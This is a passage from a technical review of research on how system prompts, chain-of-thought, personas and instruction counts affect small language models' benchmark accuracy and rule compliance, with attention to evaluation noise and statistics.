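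Hua and colleagues found that under this kind of judging, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 82.6% accuracy on ARC-Challenge, with a standard deviation of 1.0 point across the templates. A one-point gain from a system prompt tested with a single template could therefore easily be noise. The average can also hide changes in individual answers. When people checked GPT-4.1-mini's answers to 50 MATH problems, only 68% of the problems had the same verdict under all 12 templates.

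Content scoring doesn't require a language model as the judge. On MATH, Hua and colleagues got similarly stable results from software that recognises equivalent mathematical expressions. The scoring does need to accept a right answer in an unexpected form. In Ariel and colleagues' results for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on GSM8K, the model usually gave a bare number without the requested box, so its requested accuracy was 11.4% with strict scoring and 40.2% with content scoring. The measured gain from chain-of-thought was 85.4 points with strict scoring and 56.8 with content scoring. Under strict scoring, a system prompt that only taught the model to use the box would look like a large improvement in reasoning.

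The token limit must leave room for the reasoning that the prompt encourages. Ariel and colleagues ran eight models with their built-in reasoning modes on and allowed up to 30,720 tokens. Average accuracy on MATH-500 was 85.5%, but it fell to 51.7% when they counted replies longer than 3,072 tokens as wrong. Even the higher limit was too low for Qwen3.5 9B, which reached it in 83.4% of its trial replies, so they left that model out of this comparison. Reporting how many replies reach the limit in each condition reveals this problem. It is also a useful precaution for code, since code that is cut off may not run.

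A longer system prompt could also help for reasons unrelated to its advice, so the control should be a neutral prompt of similar length. Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, testing Qwen3-4B on conversations that require calling software functions. The default system prompt scored 22.9%, with an average input of 228 tokens. Repeating it roughly doubled the input to 452 tokens and scored 23.6%. A prompt with added instructions scored 37.5% with 448 tokens.

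Length alone therefore doesn't explain the gain, but the added advice may not explain all of it either. The stronger prompt also drops the default prompt's rule against any text other than the function calls, and it asks for a different call format. Liu and colleagues ran this comparison only once, but the 14.6-point gain is far larger than the change of about 3 points that they had found the random seed could cause.

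İşcan's experiment shows why a neutral prompt matters. The system prompt, based on Karl Popper's philosophy, told Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B to treat its code as a scientific conjecture and try to refute it. A problem from an extended version of HumanEval counted as solved if any of eight attempts passed the tests. The model solved 34.8% of the 164 problems without a system prompt and 56.7% with the full prompt. These two scores alone don't show how much of the gain came from Popper's method, because adding any system prompt might change the score.

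But a prompt that kept only the section headings also reached 56.7%, and a prompt of the same length with ordinary programming advice reached 54.3%. Most of the gain apparently had little to do with Popper. Programming advice could improve code by itself, so a comparison with irrelevant text of the same length would also be useful. The result also applies only to the best of eight attempts, and a prompt could raise that score by making the attempts more varied without improving the typical attempt.

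A neutral system prompt controls for the length of the input but not of the reply. Wei and colleagues tested the effect of reply length by having models write a row of dots as long as the equation needed to solve the problem, then answer. Models did no better with the dots than when they answered directly, much as with the filler text in the MATH-500 test described earlier.

Finally, the analysis should compare the two conditions question by question. If dᵢ is the score on question i with the system prompt minus the score without it, the average of dᵢ over N questions is the gain, and its standard error is

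SE = (standard deviation of dᵢ) / √N

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this paired method because some questions are easy or hard in both conditions. Subtracting the scores question by question removes much of that shared variation.

In İşcan's data, the full prompt and the headings-only prompt each solved 93 of the 164 problems, but on 24 problems only one of them succeeded. Because the totals are equal, each must have been the only one to succeed on 12 problems. The standard error of the difference is √24/164, or about 3.0 percentage points, so the 95% interval is roughly −5.9 to +5.9 points. Treating the two sets of scores as independent would widen it to about ±10.7. The experiment can therefore rule out a large benefit from the Popperian instructions on this measure, but not one of 4 or 5 points.

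Asking each question many times and averaging the results can narrow the interval further. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) reports that for two typical models with about 50% accuracy on HumanEval, the smallest detectable difference is around 11 points without pairing, 8 with pairing, and between 2 and 4 with both pairing and averaging. Averaging reduces the randomness of the replies but not the uncertainty from having only 164 questions, so detecting smaller effects takes more questions.

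## What detailed system prompts add to "think step by step"

"Let's think step by step" doesn't specify what the steps should be. Many system prompts also give the model a role, list stages to work through, or remind it to check its answer. It's hard to test by hand whether this extra text helps, because a poor result may only reflect poor wording. Two research groups have therefore used software to search for good wording.

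### A genetic search through 9,000 sentences

*SPRIG* (Zhang, Ergen and colleagues, 2024) built system prompts with a genetic algorithm. The algorithm starts with many candidate prompts, discards the weaker ones, combines and alters the stronger ones to make new candidates, and repeats.

Zhang and colleagues built their system prompts from components, usually one sentence each. They collected 300 components, mostly from earlier research, and sorted them into nine categories. Some are instructions to work step by step, and some describe other ways to approach a question, such as rephrasing it first. The rest assign the model a role or a good quality, set a style, appeal to emotion, describe high stakes, set safety rules or try to override the model's restrictions. One is an offer of a $200 tip for a correct answer. The researchers then used OpenAI's GPT-4o to generate more components until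 each category had 1,000, for a total of 9,000.

Scoring thousands of prompts on every benchmark in every round would take too long, so the researchers trained a reward model, a small network that predicts which prompts will score well. They strung random components together into 10,000 prompts, scored these on the benchmarks and trained the reward model on 100,000 pairs. For each pair, training lowered the value of

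−log σ(r₁ − r₂ − m)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the reward model's ratings of the better and the worse prompt, m is the difference between their benchmark scores, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the two prompts scored 86% and 80%, m is 6, and the value becomes small only when the ratings differ by clearly more than 6. On new prompts, the predicted and actual rankings had an average correlation of 0.59, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is accurate enough to filter out weak prompts but not to identify the best one.

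The search begins with the 9,000 components, each serving as a prompt by itself. Every round has four steps:

1. The reward model rates all the prompts, and the software discards the lower half.
2. The best tenth of the survivors produce new prompts until the population is back to 9,000. In 81.5% of cases this happens by crossover, in which the software pools the components of two prompts and draws a random selection from them, usually about as long as the two originals. Otherwise it mutates a prompt by adding, deleting, rephrasing, merging or reordering components.
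3. The software picks 100 prompts at random and scores them on the benchmarks.
4. The reward model trains on these new scores, and the next round begins.

After 25 rounds, Zhang and colleagues took the prompt with the highest accuracy on validation questions and tested it on questions the search had never used. They did this separately for Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and the slightly larger Mistral Nemo. One search took about 20 hours on four GPUs.

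### Most of the gain came from plain chain-of-thought

The table shows the average score over the three models and 42 benchmarks, on a scale from 0 to 100. Another program, ProTeGi, rewrote the "optimised" task prompts separately for each benchmark.

| System prompt | Task prompt | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | Plain | 52.3 |
| "Let's think step by step" | Plain | 59.7 |
| Found by SPRIG | Plain | 62.9 |
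| Empty | Optimised | 65.4 |
| Found by SPRIG | Optimised | 67.1 |

The search raised the score by about 10.5 points over an empty system prompt, but "Let's think step by step" alone raised it by 7.4. The remaining three points are probably real, since a paired test across benchmarks found that such a difference would arise by chance about once in 4,500 times. The exact size of the gain is less certain, because Zhang and colleagues tried around ten other settings for the search and found differences of up to 2%, which is a large part of a three-point advantage.

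Mathematics and reasoning gained the most and knowledge the least, much as with chain-of-thought in general. Zhang and colleagues suggest that knowledge questions mainly test whether the model can retrieve a stored fact, which instructions can't supply. Their "mathematics" category is unusual because it includes neither GSM8K nor MATH. It consists of short tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, such as evaluating true-or-false expressions and counting objects. BIG-Bench Hard supplies 26 of the 42 benchmarks, so the average is weighted heavily toward puzzles on which writing out the steps tends to help.

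Task prompts written for individual benchmarks did better than a single system prompt used for all 42. Using both scored highest, but the 1.7-point gain over task prompts alone narrowly missed statistical significance. Zhang and colleagues argue that the two kinds of prompt help in different ways, because 28% of the questions were answered correctly with one kind but not the other. Some of this disagreement would occur anyway. In İşcan's coding test, two prompts produced the same number of correct solutions but had different results on 24 of 164 problems.

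### What survived the search

The best prompt for Llama 3.1 8B has only two sentences, although the search could have combined dozens of instructions. The first is "Decompose the question into smaller, logical steps to find the solution", and the second gives much the same advice in other words. The prompt is essentially a request for chain-of-thought that mentions decomposition.

The other two winning prompts are similar. Mistral Nemo's instructs the model to understand the problem, devise a plan and carry it out step by step. Qwen's instructs it to split the problem into manageable tasks and address each in turn. It also instructs the model to ask clarifying questions if the problem is ambiguous, which can't help much on a benchmark because nobody will answer them.

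Across the whole population, the numbers of step-by-step components and components about how to approach a question each rose quickly and settled at two or three per prompt. Descriptions of a good trait, such as diligence, settled at about one per prompt. Zhang and colleagues think these may support other instructions, but none of the three winning prompts contains one. Roles appeared much less often than expected by chance, even though vendors often recommend them.

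The prompts helped much less on other models of similar size. On larger models from the same three families, such as Llama 3.1 70B, neither the SPRIG prompts nor the optimised task prompts gave a significant gain alone, and the two together added 1.6%. The abstract of Zhang and colleagues' paper nevertheless describes the system prompts as generalising well across model families and sizes. The results give stronger support for generalisation across languages, since the English prompts significantly improved scores on four of five multilingual benchmarks.

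Zhang and colleagues also examined the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B for 420 questions, ten from each benchmark. They used principal component analysis to plot the states along the two directions in which they varied most. The step-by-step phrase shifted all the points together, and the SPRIG prompt shifted them further in the plot. Optimised task prompts hardly moved them. They hypothesise that a system prompt moves the hidden states into a good region and a task prompt then makes small adjustments within it.

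The plot is weak evidence for this. Every question shared the same system prompt, so one would expect a common shift from almost any added text, useful or not. Usama and Chang's persona prompts also changed hidden states a great deal, with no sign that this improved the answers.

### Rewriting a prompt in response to mistakes

MetaSPO, the search by Choi and colleagues, uses criticism instead of random recombination. Its goal is a system prompt that works well on many tasks when each task also has a suitable user prompt. Let A(s, u, T) be the average score on task T with system prompt s and user prompt u. The search looks for

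s* = argmaxₛ of the average of A(s, u*, T) over all tasks T

u* = argmaxᵤ A(s, u, T), chosen separately for each task

"Argmax" means the choice that gives the highest value. The best user prompt depends on the system prompt and vice versa, so the software alternates between two loops.

The inner loop keeps the system prompt fixed and improves the user prompts. For each task, GPT-4o mini reads three questions that the small model got wrong, explains what is wrong with the current user prompt and writes three new versions. The software scores the old and new versions and keeps the best three.

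The outer loop keeps the user prompts fixed and improves the system prompt. GPT-4o mini reads two wrong answers from every task, criticises the system prompt and writes nine new versions. The software tests each version on all the tasks and keeps the best. The two loops run three times.

The criticism can be wrong about why the model failed, as one published example shows. Five players swap coloured balls, and the model must say which ball Alice ends up with. With the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant", the model wrote out all five swaps in order, but at the third it gave Dave a blue ball instead of a red one. GPT-4o mini concluded that the system prompt should encourage detailed step-by-step reasoning, although the model had already reasoned step by step and had made a mistake in one step.

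### Better reasoning or clearer instructions?

Choi and colleagues tested the finished prompts with Llama 3.2 3B on 14 tasks not used in the search, with ten different user prompts for each. They optimised one "global" system prompt for all five subject areas and a separate one for each area. The table shows average scores, with group averages calculated from their results for individual tasks.

| | Default | Chain-of-thought | Global prompt | Prompt for each area |
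|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning (3 tasks) | 42.8 | 48.3 | 49.5 | 52.2 |
| Review ratings (3) | 37.4 | 34.0 | 64.9 | 62.7 |
| Medicine (4) | 33.3 | 34.2 | 39.1 | 43.0 |
| Safety (2) | 25.0 | 26.9 | 31.3 | 36.5 |
| Answers from sources (2) | 13.4 | 14.0 | 8.6 | 16.4 |
| All 14 tasks | 32.2 | 33.2 | 41.4 | 44.5 |

Optimised prompts raised the overall average far more than chain-of-thought, which gained only one point, but most of the global prompt's gain comes from the three review tasks, in which the model reads a product review and predicts its rating from 1 to 5. These tasks rose by an average of 27.5 points and account for 64% of the total gain. The three reasoning tasks rose by 6.7 points and account for 16%.

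The global prompt scored 1.3 points higher than chain-of-thought on reasoning. That is too small to count as an improvement, since its score on one of the three tasks had a standard deviation of 3.9 points between runs. The prompt optimised specifically for reasoning scored 4 points higher than chain-of-thought. Part of that gain may come from formatting rather than better reasoning, because the prompt also says that answers should be "appropriately formatted and include necessary tags", and the scoring software looks for those tags.

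The review gains may not come from clearer task instructions. The review prompt defines every rating from 1 to 5, explains that small complaints shouldn't outweigh strong praise and specifies the answer format, but the published global prompt scored slightly higher without a rating scale or answer tags. A system prompt that Anthropic's Amanda Askell had published for the Claude assistant, unrelated to this search, also raised the review average to 54.8. The low default score may therefore reflect some problem that many longer prompts happen to fix. Counting the replies with no readable answer would help show whether format was the cause.

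Choi and colleagues got a better idea of what the system prompt contributed by keeping each one fixed and optimising the user prompts for the 14 test tasks. The default system prompt now averaged 52.4 and the optimised ones 55.2, so the advantage shrank from 12.3 points to 2.8. On reviews, a better user prompt alone raised the default's score from 37.4 to 68.9. A good description of the task could evidently provide most of what the optimised system prompts added, though they still added 3.3 points on reasoning.

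When GPT-4o mini summarised the optimised system prompts, the review average fell by 5.9 points but the reasoning average fell by only 1.4. The reasoning prompt therefore kept most of its benefit without the detail.

Answer format clearly affects scores on the tasks whose answers come from sources. An answer must exactly match the reference to get credit, so a correct answer inside a longer sentence gets none. Scores fell with the global prompt, which instructs the model to give organised answers that make the reasoning easy to follow, and rose with the prompt written for this area, which instructs it to give keywords or short phrases.

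Unlike the SPRIG prompts, the review and reasoning prompts that Choi and colleagues optimised for Llama 3.2 3B transferred well to Llama 3.1 8B. They averaged 70.1 across the two areas, compared with 55.9 for the default and 59.6 for chain-of-thought. Prompts optimised for the 8B model itself averaged 69.8. Information about how to rate a review may be useful to any model, while the best way to start step-by-step reasoning may depend more on a model's training. The published averages for this test don't separate reviews from reasoning, so the reasoning prompt may have transferred less well than the combined average suggests.

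Choi and colleagues also ran SPRIG on their own tasks, and its global prompt averaged 43.0 on reasoning, below plain chain-of-thought. They ran it for only 3 rounds instead of 25 to limit its cost, so this isn't a fair test of the method.

Choi and colleagues got somewhat better answers when the optimised text was in the system message than when it was in the user's message, except on the reasoning tasks.

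### Personas

Optimised prompts, like many that people write themselves, often open with a role, such as "You are a logical reasoning assistant". *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023) tested whether roles help with factual questions. It tried 162 roles, including occupations such as lawyer and relationships such as mother, on 2,410 multiple-choice questions from 26 MMLU subjects. The tests used nine open-weight models with between 3 and 72 billion parameters.

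None of the roles did significantly better than no role, and some did worse. Roles that matched the subject, such as a lawyer for law questions, did about 0.4 percentage points better than mismatched ones. Telling the model whom it was talking to worked slightly better than giving it a role.

Accuracy rose considerably when Zheng and colleagues picked the best role for each question after seeing the results. This is weak evidence that roles help, because with 162 attempts at a four-choice question, a few will often be right by luck. Most methods of choosing the role in advance barely beat a random choice, and with Qwen2.5-72B they did worse.

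MMLU mainly tests knowledge, so a role could still help with reasoning. Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested this in 2025 on 27 tasks, including GSM8K, seven areas of MATH and several logic puzzles. Their nine models included Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B.

The study tested two kinds of expert role. A fixed expert, such as "expert in math", stays the same for a whole task. The other kind changes with each question, because a larger model reads the question and names a suitable speciality, which can be as narrow as Minoan civilisation. Only the fixed kind resembles an ordinary system prompt. Across all the models and tasks, fixed experts had no significant effect, while the narrower specialities gave small but significant gains. Results also differed consistently between subjects. Expert roles helped or did no harm in history, but they lowered scores or made no difference in physics and engineering.

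The same researchers tested twelve names and six favourite colours, details that should make no difference. With Llama 3.1 8B, names had a significant effect on 59% of the tasks. That figure is probably too high, because it compares the model without a persona to the worst of the twelve names, and the worst of twelve scores will usually be low even if names have no effect. But names and colours also lowered accuracy on average, so picking the worst case doesn't explain all of the harm.

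Luz de Araujo and colleagues tried to fix this by adding instructions. One version told the model that irrelevant attributes should not affect the quality of its answers. Another had it answer without a persona first, then revise the answer. Both reduced sensitivity to names and colours in models with at least 70 billion parameters, but smaller models got worse, so for them it is safer to leave out an irrelevant detail than to explain that it is irrelevant.

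### A one-line instruction on a patent exam

When a test is small, even one extra sentence in a prompt can look far more useful than it is. In *Can Large Language Models Understand As Well As Apply Patent Regulations*, Khera, Alamian and colleagues (2025) gave models the legal questions from twelve years of a European exam for patent attorneys. Each question has four statements to mark as true or false, making 480 statements in total, and guessing would get about 50% of them right.

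With the added line "Please answer the question with justifications!", Llama 3.1 8B's reported accuracy across all the years rose from 48% to 50%. In a separate experiment it rose from 45% to 57%, but that experiment used only one question with four statements, which the model answered repeatedly at different temperature settings. The second result can show how stable the answers are, but not whether the instruction would help with other questions.

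The two-point gain on the full exam is smaller than the standard error of a single score, which is about 2.3 points. Even with the instruction, the model did no better than guessing, so there is no sign that the justifications helped it apply patent law. Without the instruction, it sometimes replied with one word and sometimes explained its answer, so the baseline already included some reasoning.

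In Khera and colleagues' results for the full exam, the 8B model scored 50%, Llama 3.1 405B scored 63%, and OpenAI's o1 scored 82%. These results don't support their conclusion that asking for reasons can often close most of the gap between small and large models.

A second copy of Llama 3.1 8B, run on a local server and given one question at a time, scored 55%. But it marked 78% of the statements as false, and marking every statement as false would have scored 54%.

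### Calling the same model under different prompts

A long system prompt puts all its instructions into one context, where the model has to follow them while it solves the problem. Ebouky, Bartezzaghi and Rigotti (2025), in *Eliciting Reasoning in Language Models with Cognitive Tools*, gave each instruction its own call to the model instead. They wrote prompts for four operations:

- "Understand question" identifies the concepts involved and breaks the problem into steps, without solving it.
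- "Recall related" produces two or three similar problems with worked solutions.
- "Examine answer" looks for errors in the reasoning so far.
- "Backtracking" finds the step where the reasoning went wrong and suggests another approach.

The system prompt lists these tools and lets the model decide when to use them. When the model writes a call to one, the software pauses the reply and runs the same model separately with that tool's prompt. It then inserts the output into the original reply, and the model continues from there.

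Ebouky and colleagues compared the tools with an eight-step scaffold that Kramer and Baumann published in 2024. Its steps are to restate the problem, list the given information, identify what to find, assign and define variables, set up equations, solve them and verify the solution. The test had 50 mathematics problems, and the baseline prompt contained only a request to solve each one, so the model could still write out its work. The table shows percent accuracy.

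| | Baseline | Eight-step scaffold | Cognitive tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.8 | 74.0 | 80.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.9 | 47.1 | 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 79.6 | 82.0 | 88.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52.8 | 66.0 | 80.0 |

The scaffold helped both large models but neither small one. The small models' scores fell by less than one problem out of 50, which may be noise. The small models may have had trouble carrying out all eight steps, or they may already have been doing the useful ones.

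With the tools, Llama 3.1 8B gained 11 points. The "understand question" tool alone achieved most of this gain, scoring 59.4%. "Backtracking" scored 57.2%, "recall related" 53.2% and "examine answer" 50.9%, all averaged over 16 runs. The advice in "understand question" overlaps heavily with the first half of the scaffold, so the advice itself probably doesn't explain the difference between 59.4% and 47.1%.

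Ebouky and colleagues attribute the difference to running each operation in its own call, where the model gets only the relevant information and other instructions can't interfere. But each call also adds computation, and the researchers let the model generate code as an additional tool, although the system prompt restricts Python to calling the listed tools. If code did any of the arithmetic, the gain isn't due to prompts alone. The researchers didn't test code without the cognitive tools, or extra calls with neutral prompts, so how much of the gain comes from separating the operations remains unknown.

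Llama 3.1 8B also improved on harder tests. Its accuracy rose from 5.8% to 8.8% on AIME 2024, from 20.3% to 28.0% on 83 problems from the AMC competitions, and from 43.2% to 50.7% on MATH-500. However, the MATH-500 baseline is low. NVIDIA measured 50.4% for the same model without any cognitive tools, so different wording or scoring may raise the score about as much as all four tools did.

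## How many instructions a small model can carry out

Every instruction in a system prompt gives the model one more thing to get right. This may be one reason the eight-step scaffold that Ebouky and colleagues tested helped large models but not small ones. Instructions can also conflict, as when one requires a single paragraph and another requires five bullet points.

A long prompt also competes with the question for the model's attention. Each attention head gives every available token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. If a head spread its weight evenly, a 50-token question would get half of it after a 50-token system prompt but only 5% after a 950-token one. Real heads don't spread their weight evenly and can learn to pick out the question, so the actual loss may be much smaller.

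Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that when a prompt is much longer than the task, the model will, with high probability, give the same answer to every question that has the same length and ends in the same token. The theorem describes a trend for very long prompts, so it doesn't give a word limit for Llama 3.1 8B.

### Ten rules at 95% each

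Suppose a model obeys any single rule 95% of the time, and its failures on different rules are independent. The chance that it obeys all n rules is then

P(all n rules) = 0.95ⁿ

If a model follows each rule 95% of the time, independently of the others, it will follow all the rules in a ten-rule prompt in about 60% of replies (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). With twenty rules, this falls to about 36%, because the model has more chances to fail even though it follows each rule just as reliably.

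Real failures are not independent, because all the rules apply to the same reply. A word limit, for example, leaves less room for required phrases. In a programming test in *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept its lines to 79 characters 97% of the time when that was the only style rule, but 2% of the time when there were five others. Kutomanov (2026) points out in *Instruction Capacity* that such data can't separate the model's own limits from the greater difficulty of the combined task.

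Harada and colleagues also tested the independence assumption on six models, using writing tasks with up to ten compatible rules. They first measured how often each model obeyed each rule by itself and multiplied these rates. With ten rules, the product differed from the actual share of replies that obeyed every rule by an average of 34 percentage points. When they multiplied the rates measured with all ten rules present, the difference was only 2 points. The first calculation therefore fails mainly because models obey each rule less often when there are others.

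### Small open models with up to ten rules

The writing test is the best evidence here on small open-weight models. Each model gets the same 216 tasks, each with one to ten rules, and a program checks every rule. One task is to write a blog post about sleep with exactly two bullet points, at least six uses of the letter m, two placeholders in square brackets, at least 400 words and no use of "reason" or "review".

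The table shows the percentage of individual rules obeyed, followed by the percentage of replies that obeyed all of them.

| Rules | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82 / 82 | 91 / 91 | 80 / 80 |
| 3 | 85 / 62 | 84 / 59 | 71 / 36 |
| 5 | 81 / 32 | 81 / 37 | 65 / 8 |
| 10 | 72 / 2 | 74 / 4 | 55 / 0 |

With ten rules, Llama obeyed 72% of them, but only 2% of its replies obeyed all ten. If failures were independent, about 4% of replies would comply fully at that rate, compared with about 14% if the rate had stayed at 82%. Gemma 2 2B's success rate per rule fell further, and none of its replies complied fully when given eight or more rules.

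Size alone doesn't determine the result. Given ten rules, Qwen2.5-72B also followed all of them in only 2% of replies, while OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, reached 78% at its highest effort setting. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, scored 38%, twice the score of DeepSeek's ordinary model, V3. In one published example, R1 works through the rules in its reasoning before replying.

A single difficult rule can also sharply lower the overall score. In the programming test, Llama's full compliance fell from 65% with one style rule to 2% with six. Harada and colleagues attribute much of this drop to a rule requiring two-space indentation, which Llama and the Gemma models almost never followed. Python code normally uses four spaces, so the rule probably conflicts with a strong pattern from training.

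People who test their own prompts should check such rules with software where they can. When prompts had ten rules, GPT-4o judged 66% of replies fully compliant, while the checking program passed only 21%.

### Conflicting rules and a rewritten prompt

Harada and colleagues removed conflicting rules from their test, but real system prompts often contain some. In *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) kept conflicting rules in. They drew between 1 and 20 rules at random from a pool of 22 and added them to requests for advice. They tested three closed models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, and no small open-weight ones.

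Each model followed a single rule about 96% of the time. When given twenty rules, Claude followed 60% of them, Gemini 43% and GPT-5-mini 20%. These figures are percentages of individual rules followed, so they can't be compared with the rates of full compliance above.

Part of the loss was unavoidable because some rules conflict. One rule requires the whole reply to be valid JSON, a strict data format, which makes it impossible to follow nine others, including several that require headings or bullet points. The published list of impossible pairs implies that no reply could obey more than 18 of the 22 rules. In one example with eight rules, GPT-5-mini produced valid JSON, which broke four of the other rules, and gave no indication that it had dropped them.

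Anand and Chattaraj tested all 231 pairs of rules for conflicts. For rules A and B, they calculated

interaction = P(A and B) − P(A) × P(B)

The first term is how often the model obeyed both rules, and the product is what independence would predict. A negative result means the rules interfere with each other, and a positive one means they help each other. Fifteen pairs are logically impossible. Claude had significant conflicts in 26 of the other 216, or 12%, although the printed 95% interval, 4.6% to 11.6%, doesn't contain that share. Claude always obeyed "exactly 5 bullets" and "include an Assumptions section" separately, but never together. The rules helped each other in 42 pairs for Claude.

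GPT-5-mini had the fewest conflicting pairs of the three models, yet its compliance fell the most, so conflicts don't fully explain the drop. The number of rules apparently reduces compliance too.

The researchers then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite each set of rules once. The rewrite grouped related rules, merged overlapping ones, stated which rule took priority in a conflict, and ended with an instruction to check every item. It raised GPT-5-mini's compliance by an average of 11.0 points and Gemini's by 3.3 across sets of 8 to 20 rules. Claude's compliance fell by 1.2 points, which could be chance.

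Adding padding or reordering the rules barely helped GPT-5-mini, so the gain seems to come from the rewriting itself. Even with the rewritten prompt, the model broke about two-thirds of the rules when it had twenty. With twenty rules, the smaller GPT-5-nano gained only 6.0 points, compared with 11.8 for GPT-5-mini. A very weak model may therefore gain less from a clearer prompt, and the results don't show how much an 8-billion-parameter Llama would gain. The study also didn't test a prompt that a competent person wrote from scratch.

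### Eighty rules and beyond

*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tested many more rules at once, from 10 to 160 for a short essay. Five rules stayed the same throughout, including an exact closing sentence and a fixed number of paragraphs. The rest required or banned particular words. The five models included two open-weight Qwen models, but they have 27 and 35 billion parameters, so neither is small.

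With 10 rules, the models followed every rule in 59% to 94% of their essays, depending on the model. With 40 rules, the range was 9% to 31%. With 80, Gemini Flash followed every rule in about 3 of 160 essays, Qwen 27B in 1, and the other three models in none.

If a model obeyed each of 80 rules 95% of the time, independently, only 1.7% of its essays would be perfect. A model can therefore follow most of its instructions and still have a rate of perfect essays near zero. Even a strong model shouldn't be expected to follow all 80 rules in one essay.

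Eliav also compared rules in the system prompt with the same rules in the user's message. With 160 rules, putting them in the user's message instead raised compliance by 5.1 points for Qwen 35B but lowered it by 1.8 for Qwen 27B. Headings and bullet points had no consistent advantage over plain text. Testing these choices on the model in question makes more sense than following a general guideline.

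### Capacity on a text without meaning

To measure a model's limit without the complications of real writing, Kutomanov used rules that replace one word with another in a list of words without meaning. Each rule affects only its own words, so obeying one never makes another impossible to obey. A program can determine the right word at every position.

Kutomanov tested only GPT-4o mini, a closed model. It received 2,958 requests with up to 256 rules, which gave 642,430 replacements to check. Kutomanov defines instruction capacity as the number of rules at which a given share of replacements is still correct. At 95%, capacity was about 37 or 38 rules. It fell to 18 or 19 when every word in the text had to be replaced.

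Difficulty depends on more than the number of rules. Given eight rules, GPT-4o mini made about half of the replacements correctly when the text contained only eight different words, but nearly all of them when it contained 64, even though that text was longer. A system prompt may also be easier to follow if most of its rules apply only occasionally.

The capacity is an average for single replacements, so a reply at that limit would still usually contain mistakes. It was also measured on a task that requires no understanding or planning. Someone writing a scaffold for word problems can't assume that GPT-4o mini, let alone Llama 3.2 3B, can carry out 37 reasoning steps.

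### What extra rules do to accuracy

All these studies measure how well a model follows instructions, which is different from whether it solves the problem correctly. In Harada and colleagues' programming test, the share of programs that worked stayed fairly stable as the number of style rules grew, but the share that both worked and followed every rule fell sharply.

*Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) offers a way to separate a small model's ability to follow instructions from its ability to answer questions. It keeps only the questions that the model answers correctly under the usual instruction, then tells the model to give something other than the standard answer. The failure rate is the share of these questions on which the model still gives the standard answer. Without the first step, a model that couldn't answer any of the questions would appear to follow the instruction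 every time.

Extra rules can still make the answer itself worse. In *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this with rules that should not have made the problems harder. For each problem a model had already solved, they described five features of its successful reply, such as the method and length, added these descriptions to the problem as rules, and ran the model again. The table shows the percentage of these problems that each model still solved.

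| | Mathematics | Questions combining several facts | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 65.3 | 65.6 | 61.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.5 | 58.4 | 51.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.2 | 69.8 | 55.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7 | 85.0 | 92.6 |

Some of these losses have nothing to do with the rules. A model may solve a problem once by luck and fail the next time, and a longer or differently worded question may also make it fail. Qi and colleagues therefore paraphrased the mathematics problems to the same length as the versions with rules, but without adding any rules. Llama still solved 92.6% of them, so the rules account for about 5 of the 13 points it lost. They account for about 6 of the 13 or 14 points Qwen2.5-7B lost.

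Performance fell most with the first few rules, then levelled off. In some failures the model reasoned incorrectly, while in others it found the core solution but didn't present it as the task required. The model attended more to the rules in failed replies than in successful ones. This could mean that rules draw attention away from the problem, or that a model attends more to the rules because it is already struggling.

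A single rule can be enough to lower a model's accuracy. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026), Mittal combined formatting rules with ordinary benchmark questions. Kutomanov's review of the field reports that one model's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 93% to 27%. The drop is so large that it would be worth checking whether the scoring software could still find the answers.

### Longer prompts in reasoning tests

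Few experiments vary the length or detail of a prompt and measure reasoning in models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The most direct one is in *Adaptive Prompt Structure Factorization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K.

| Prompt length (tokens) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 362 | 89.6 |
| 500 | 83.5 |
| 653 | 80.6 |
| 1,260 | 76.5 |

They conclude that small models need concise prompts. The trend is clear, but it comes from four prompts, and they don't explain how the prompts differed. The longer prompts could have contained worse advice or more distracting examples. In their main experiment, the same model scored only 82.8% with "Let's think step by step", which is far shorter than any of the four, so the best length depends on what the prompt says.

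Repeating a tool-calling prompt hardly changed Qwen3-4B's score, so length itself may not be the main problem. Zhang and colleagues' optimised prompts contained only two or three strategy components, which suggests that extra advice may simply stop helping.

For very small models, most of the benefit may come from simply asking the model to reason. In *FOR-Prompting* (2025), Llama 3.2 1B scored 7% on GSM8K with a plain prompt and 23% with chain-of-thought. A more elaborate protocol, in which the model responds to objections and revises its answer, did about as well as chain-of-thought. All these scores are far below the 44.4% that Meta reports for the model with eight worked examples, so the setup may have lowered them.

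A detailed prompt may also fail to get a small model to reason at all. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Improves Context-Aware Translation with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that smaller models often performed worse or formatted their answers badly when given more complex prompts. Llama 3.2's replies rarely exceeded 10 tokens, even when the prompt asked for reasoning.

System prompts can also control how much a model writes. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B system prompts that produced replies of different lengths. On both GSM8K and MATH-500, the model made the fewest errors when its replies were of intermediate length. Even a short prompt can therefore increase errors if it makes the model write overly detailed working.

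*DETAIL Matters* (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion, finding that more specific prompts improved accuracy on 30 new reasoning tasks, especially those that involve following a procedure. It also found that smaller models gain more, but it tested only GPT-4 and o3-mini, so this result doesn't apply directly to small open-weight models.

### A checking scaffold for Phi-3.5-mini

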